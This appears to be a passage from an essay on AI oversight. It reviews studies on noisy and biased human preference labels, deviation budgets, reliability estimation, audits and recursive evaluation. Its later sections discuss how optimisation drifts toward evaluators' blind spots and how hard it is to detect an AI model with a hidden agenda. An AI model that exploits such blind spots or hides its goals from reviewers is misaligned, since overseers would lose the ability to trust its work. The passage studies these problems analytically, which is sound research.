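These experiments used questions with known answers, but much of the work that needs oversight has no known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how consistently experts judge one such kind of work, proposals for AI safety research.

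Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. If a researcher scored one proposal higher than another, that counted as a preference for the higher-scored one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the one who supplied the label reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only labels given with strong confidence and a difference of at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%, but these were unusually clear cases.

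The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, plus or minus about 10 points. The other leading models scored as low as 41%, but there were too few pairs to clearly distinguish any of their results from chance.

If the labels were always right, 77% agreement would mean that researchers pick the better proposal 77% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. But each label is also one researcher's noisy judgement. Suppose every researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

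p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77.

This gives p = 87% and a utility difference of about 1.9. A perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time.

For the original, unselected scores, 53% agreement gives p = 62%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote would need about 100 independent researchers per pair to be right 95% of the time, compared with 12 for the selected pairs. This estimate assumes the 53% reflects some shared judgement, but that figure is also consistent with none.

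Some of the disagreement would average out over many researchers. Misread proposals accounted for 17% of it, perhaps because researchers had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. But another 21% came from researchers weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in those cases there may be no single utility to estimate.

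High agreement wouldn't prove that the experts were right either. The equation for p has a second solution, 13%. Researchers who shared a mistaken idea of good research could pick the worse proposal 87% of the time and still agree with each other on 77% of pairs.

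## When human judgements are biased as well as noisy

When experts share a mistake, asking more of them doesn't help, because random errors average out as answers accumulate and shared errors don't.

Suppose a noisy judge picks the better of two chapters 60% of the time, whatever the pair. A biased judge always picks the better chapter on 95% of pairs and always picks the worse one on the other 5%. With one answer per pair, the biased judge is far more accurate. But a majority vote of 300 independent answers from noisy judges is right at least 99.7% of the time on any pair, while asking the biased judge repeatedly leaves its accuracy at 95%.

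Answers can also be noisy and biased at once. Suppose chapter A is better than chapter B by 0.4, but readers prefer B 60% of the time because its prose is more confident. Under the logistic curve, a system would estimate that B is better by 0.4.

| Answers | 95% interval for A's utility minus B's |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.02 to 0.14 |
| 1,000 | −0.59 to −0.23 |
| 10,000 | −0.46 to −0.35 |

The interval narrows around the wrong value. A system that stops asking once the interval excludes zero, as AURORA does, would stop after about 185 answers. It would then choose B every time and lose 0.4 in each round. A width test would not catch this error, because it detects only uncertainty and the interval is already narrow.

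### A budget for deviations

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, limit how far human answers can deviate from the truth in total and ask how much regret this deviation adds. Their theorems cover noisy comparisons at a single level of evaluation, but not width-based querying, because every source answers in every round.

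In each round, or episode, the system writes one draft and a fixed reference policy writes another. M sources, such as historians or AI judges, each pick the better draft. In episode k, an ideal judge would prefer the system's draft with probability p*ₖ, while source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. The deviation budget ω limits the total difference for each source over K episodes:

Σₖ |pₖᵐ − p*ₖ| ≤ ω.

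For example, if a source prefers the system's draft 63% of the time when the ideal judge would prefer it 60% of the time, it uses 0.03 of the budget in that episode.

Regret is the win probability the system loses against the reference, by the ideal judge's standard. If the system already knows how its environment works and utility is a weighted sum of d features, regret is at most on the order of

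d√(K/M) + dω,

ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of the larger of √(K/M) and ω.

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two cases that produce the same answers:

1. There are two styles. By the ideal judge's standard, one beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½. Style A is better in one case and style B in the other.
2. Every source tosses a fair coin. This deviates from the ideal judge by ω/K when the system picks the better style and by nothing when it picks the worse one, so the total stays within the budget.
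3. The answers reveal nothing about which case is real. In at least one case, the system therefore picks the worse style in half the episodes or more, on average, and loses at least ω/2 in total.

With 10,000 episodes and ω = 100, the sources only have to say 50% where the ideal judge would say 51%.

Extra sources reduce the noise but not the bias. The table gives √(K/M) + ω for 10,000 episodes, ignoring d and other factors.

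| Deviation budget ω | 1 source | 25 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 120 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,020 | 1,010 |

Adding sources helps until √(K/M) falls to about ω. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all the sources are biased in the same direction; opposite biases would partly cancel out. If the system also has to learn how its environment works, the bound gains another term that grows as √K. Extra sources don't reduce this term, because collecting more opinions about the same draft provides no further information about the environment.

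### Giving less weight to influential answers

A system that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues show that on some problems its regret is on the order of ω√K, capped at K. With 10,000 episodes, one source and ω = 10, that is 1,000 instead of 110. The system makes its confidence set wide enough for noise but not for bias, so the set can exclude the true utility function. The system then keeps choosing drafts that score well only under the wrong utility functions.

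Their algorithm, RL-MSIP, widens the confidence set to allow for ω and gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar kinds of draft, which can move the estimate a long way because few earlier answers constrain it. The algorithm measures this influence, Υ, by how much the remaining utility functions disagree about the new comparison relative to earlier ones. If Υ is above 1, the answer gets a weight of 1/√Υ, so a comparison with Υ = 16 counts a quarter as much as a familiar one. This limits the damage from each biased answer, so the total damage grows with ω rather than ω√K.

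The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance. The guarantee applies only if ω does not exceed this limit, but a higher limit makes the regret bound larger.

A more basic difficulty is that the budget must cover any drafts the system might write. Suppose historians prefer a certain kind of draft 60% of the time, but the ideal judge would prefer it 40% of the time. Each comparison involving such a draft uses up 0.2 of the budget. If such drafts appear in 5% of 10,000 episodes, they use up 100. But the system could write one in every episode, so the budget has to be 2,000. The budget, and therefore the regret bound, then grows in proportion to K, which is no better than the bound for a system that never learns. The theorem is therefore more useful for errors that fade or come in short bursts than for a permanent bias.

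Training can also push a system towards the blind spot. Suppose a reference model's drafts are all equally good, but people overrate one kind, which makes up 5% of them, by 1 unit. With λ = 0.2, the policy that maximises the penalised objective under people's ratings writes that kind 89% of the time. Gaikwad (2025) gives the general condition in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*: as optimisation gets stronger, the share of misjudged cases grows for as long as their estimated utility is above average.

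### Estimating who is reliable

If some people make more mistakes than others, a system can try to find out who they are. The usual way is to include test questions with known answers. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do without them by estimating utilities and reliability together. In their model, worker s prefers x to y with probability

F(cₛ(u(x) − u(y))),

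where F is the logistic curve and cₛ is the worker's reliability. A fully reliable worker has cₛ = 1, one who answers at random has cₛ = 0, and one who deliberately gives wrong answers has cₛ = −1.

The algorithm starts with rough estimates of the utilities and of each worker's reliability, then updates them in turn. Workers who often contradict the current utility estimates get a lower reliability, so their answers count for less in the next utility estimate. If a worker's reliability is negative, their answers count in reverse. Shejole and colleagues prove that this process converges, but not that it converges to the true utilities.

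The new method was tested on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit put 79.0% of pairs in the right order by actual age, and the new method put 79.2% in the right order. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, which may have left little room for improvement. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%.

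The method was more useful when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who answered at random, always chose the same side or reversed the right answer. As the share of spammers rose to 44% of all workers, the ordinary fit became much worse, while the new method and two similar ones worsened least.

These results depend on knowing which group to believe. If every utility and every reliability changes sign, the model predicts the same answers. The data therefore can't distinguish workers who are mostly right from workers who are mostly wrong, so researchers have to assume that the workers are mostly right.

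The model also gives each worker a single reliability. A historian who is right on 95% of pairs gets a high reliability, so the system treats that historian as reliable on the other 5% too. If all the historians share a blind spot, they don't even contradict each other on those pairs.

### Auditing a small share of answers

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) allows an evaluator's reliability to vary with the context, so an evaluator can, for example, be honest about battles but biased about treaties. The evaluators give noisy scores rather than comparisons, there is only one level of evaluation, and the method has no width test.

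They argue that without some access to the truth, regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof has a gap because its two cases produce different feedback, with a minority of evaluators dissenting in one and everyone agreeing in the other. But the conclusion follows from a different pair of cases. Suppose that for paragraphs about treaties, 20% of evaluators score narrative higher, 20% score analysis higher by the same amount, and 60% score both equally. Either group of 20% could be the honest evaluators. The scores are the same in both cases, so in one of them the system picks the worse style at least half the time. If 500 of 10,000 paragraphs are about treaties and the styles differ in quality by 0.2, the system loses at least 50 on average in that case, and this minimum doubles for an essay twice as long.

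Their solution is to audit a random share p of the rounds to find out whether the option the system chose was actually good. For the war essay, this might mean sending someone to the archives. The algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses the audits to learn in which contexts to trust each evaluator, and it weights every score by that trust. Trusting a biased evaluator is worse than distrusting an honest one, because the bias doesn't average out, while distrust only wastes data. For example, throwing away three-quarters of the good scores doubles the part of the regret bound that comes from learning utilities.

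Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over T rounds is at most

√(Tv/p) + d√T + εT,

where v measures how complicated the boundary between trustworthy and untrustworthy contexts is, and ε is the largest bias that still counts as trustworthy. The table uses d = 20, v = 21, p = 5% and ε = 0.01.

| Rounds | Learning when to trust | Learning utilities | Tolerated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
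| 1 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |

The tolerated-bias term grows in proportion to T and exceeds the other two terms combined after about 16 million rounds. Audits identify evaluators with little bias, but the algorithm does not correct their remaining bias.

Ghasemi and Crowley simulated ten evaluators. Two were honest, three were honest in half of the contexts and reversed their scores in the rest, and five praised everything. Regret levelled off at around 100 with audits but kept growing without them. Among the methods without audits, taking the median score was even worse than using the raw scores. Auditing 1% of rounds was too little, and auditing more than about 5% brought little further improvement. The written results don't include a figure for a system that learns from the audits alone, so it is unclear how much the evaluators'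 scores added.

The theorem allows noisy audits, but they must be right more often than not in every context. An auditor with the same blind spot as the evaluators would therefore be no use.

### When nobody knows where the answers mislead

Random audits mostly check contexts where people are already reliable. Gaikwad studies how much it would help to know where answers mislead. In the model, answers mislead in a share h of contexts, where people choose one option with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Two candidate worlds differ only in which option is better in those contexts. Everywhere else, people choose either option with equal probability. The model covers noisy comparisons at a single level and lets the system choose when to ask, but the system doesn't use a width test to decide.

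Suppose the system wants to cut its expected loss to 1/r of the loss from picking the wrong world. Without any help, it needs at least about

ln(r/4) / (8hε²)

queries. With an oracle that flags the misleading contexts, it needs at most

ln(r) / (2hε²).

For h = 5%, ε = 0.1 and r = 100, these formulas give a lower bound of about 800 queries without the flag and an upper bound of about 4,600 with it. Since the lower bound is the smaller number, the two theorems don't prove that the flag helps.

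The flag reduces the number of questions for the historian. The figure of 4,600 counts every context the system looks at, but only 5% of them need a question, so the historian answers about 230. If a system couldn't tell the contexts apart and pooled all its answers, the coin-toss answers from the other contexts would dilute a shift of 10 percentage points to half a point, and Hoeffding's inequality would give about 92,000 answers. Gaikwad's system would avoid this problem even without the flag, because it has both candidate worlds and can identify the misleading contexts as those where the two worlds disagree.

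The definition of a misleading answer causes more trouble because it depends on which option is better. Suppose people favour the better option with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in another, and the better option differs between the worlds. If there are only two options, people favour the same one with the same probability in both worlds, so the worlds can't be told apart, however many answers are collected.

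The formulas make sense if people favour the better option in both worlds, but then their answers are weak evidence rather than misleading. In that case, the formulas describe how hard it is to find rare, informative questions. When answers do mislead, the system needs information from another source, such as an audit.

### When people disagree without being wrong

A deviation budget treats every departure from one ideal judge as an error, but readers who want different things from an essay may all be judging it correctly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well a policy learned from such readers' pooled comparisons can serve them on average. Their measure, distortion, is again the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the policy's average utility. Their results cover noisy comparisons at a single level, without width-based querying.

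With utilities between 0 and 1, one answer per person and a logistic curve of steepness η, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. The formula is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line.

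The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. With η = 5, suppose 20% of readers give one special draft a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special draft 0 and all the others 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but on the logistic curve it shifts the win rate only about four times as far. The majority is four times as large, so the two effects nearly cancel and every draft beats every other almost exactly half the time. The special draft has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but readers' answers can't be used to identify it.

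The von Neumann winner reaches this limit, but ordinary reward learning can do far worse when developers also keep the model close to a reference model. Suppose η = 5 and there are three drafts:

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Win rate against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

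If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted utility of B is slightly higher than that of A. A would beat B 71% of the time, but the data contain hardly any comparisons between the two. If the reference model almost never writes C and the developers allow only small changes, the system has to choose between A and B. It picks B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio of A's average utility to B's can grow exponentially with η. The von Neumann winner keeps its guarantee under the same restriction.

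More careful historians wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody in these examples makes systematic mistakes. Asking each person several questions could help in principle, since the pattern of one person's answers might reveal a minority with strong preferences. But the lower bound still applies to most standard voting rules. Whitfill and Slocum's method measures strength of preference more directly, by asking what people would pay for the better response.

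### Errors that the parts share

Shared errors can also do damage in recursive evaluation, when the judgements of the parts are combined. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether the next model will have a hidden agenda. Splitting a safety assessment into parts does not remove this task.

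In the example of ten reassuring papers, a shared assumption that might be false greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a hidden agenda is as likely as not, and each paper's result is three times as likely if there is none. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden agenda falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would look just as reassuring either way. The chance of a hidden agenda is then about 1 in 21, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change it.

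A defender of recursive evaluation can reply that people who weigh evidence without any protocol face the same correlated errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors, but they expect those in AI research to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents also share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide. Both reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much harder these errors are to catch.

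Another reply is that a protocol can represent correlations explicitly. Prover-estimator debate does this, but only for a few subclaims at a time, and the probabilities still have to be right. Checking pairs of papers for shared assumptions may not be enough, because a group of papers can be dependent even if every pair is independent.

It may be easier to combine fewer pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it found. The new studies would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People could then check a handful of studies carefully. But if the original studies all share a false assumption, the new ones could score well by repeating it.

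The defender's best reply is probably to test protocols on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use a protocol on problems that experts have already solved, or AI agents could work on research finished after their training data ends. Like the audits, these tests could find shared errors without checking everything, provided the test questions resemble the ones that matter. That condition might hold for a history essay, because the archives can be checked. It is much harder to meet when judging whether an advanced AI system is safe, because nobody can safely let a possibly dangerous system act freely to check the assessment.
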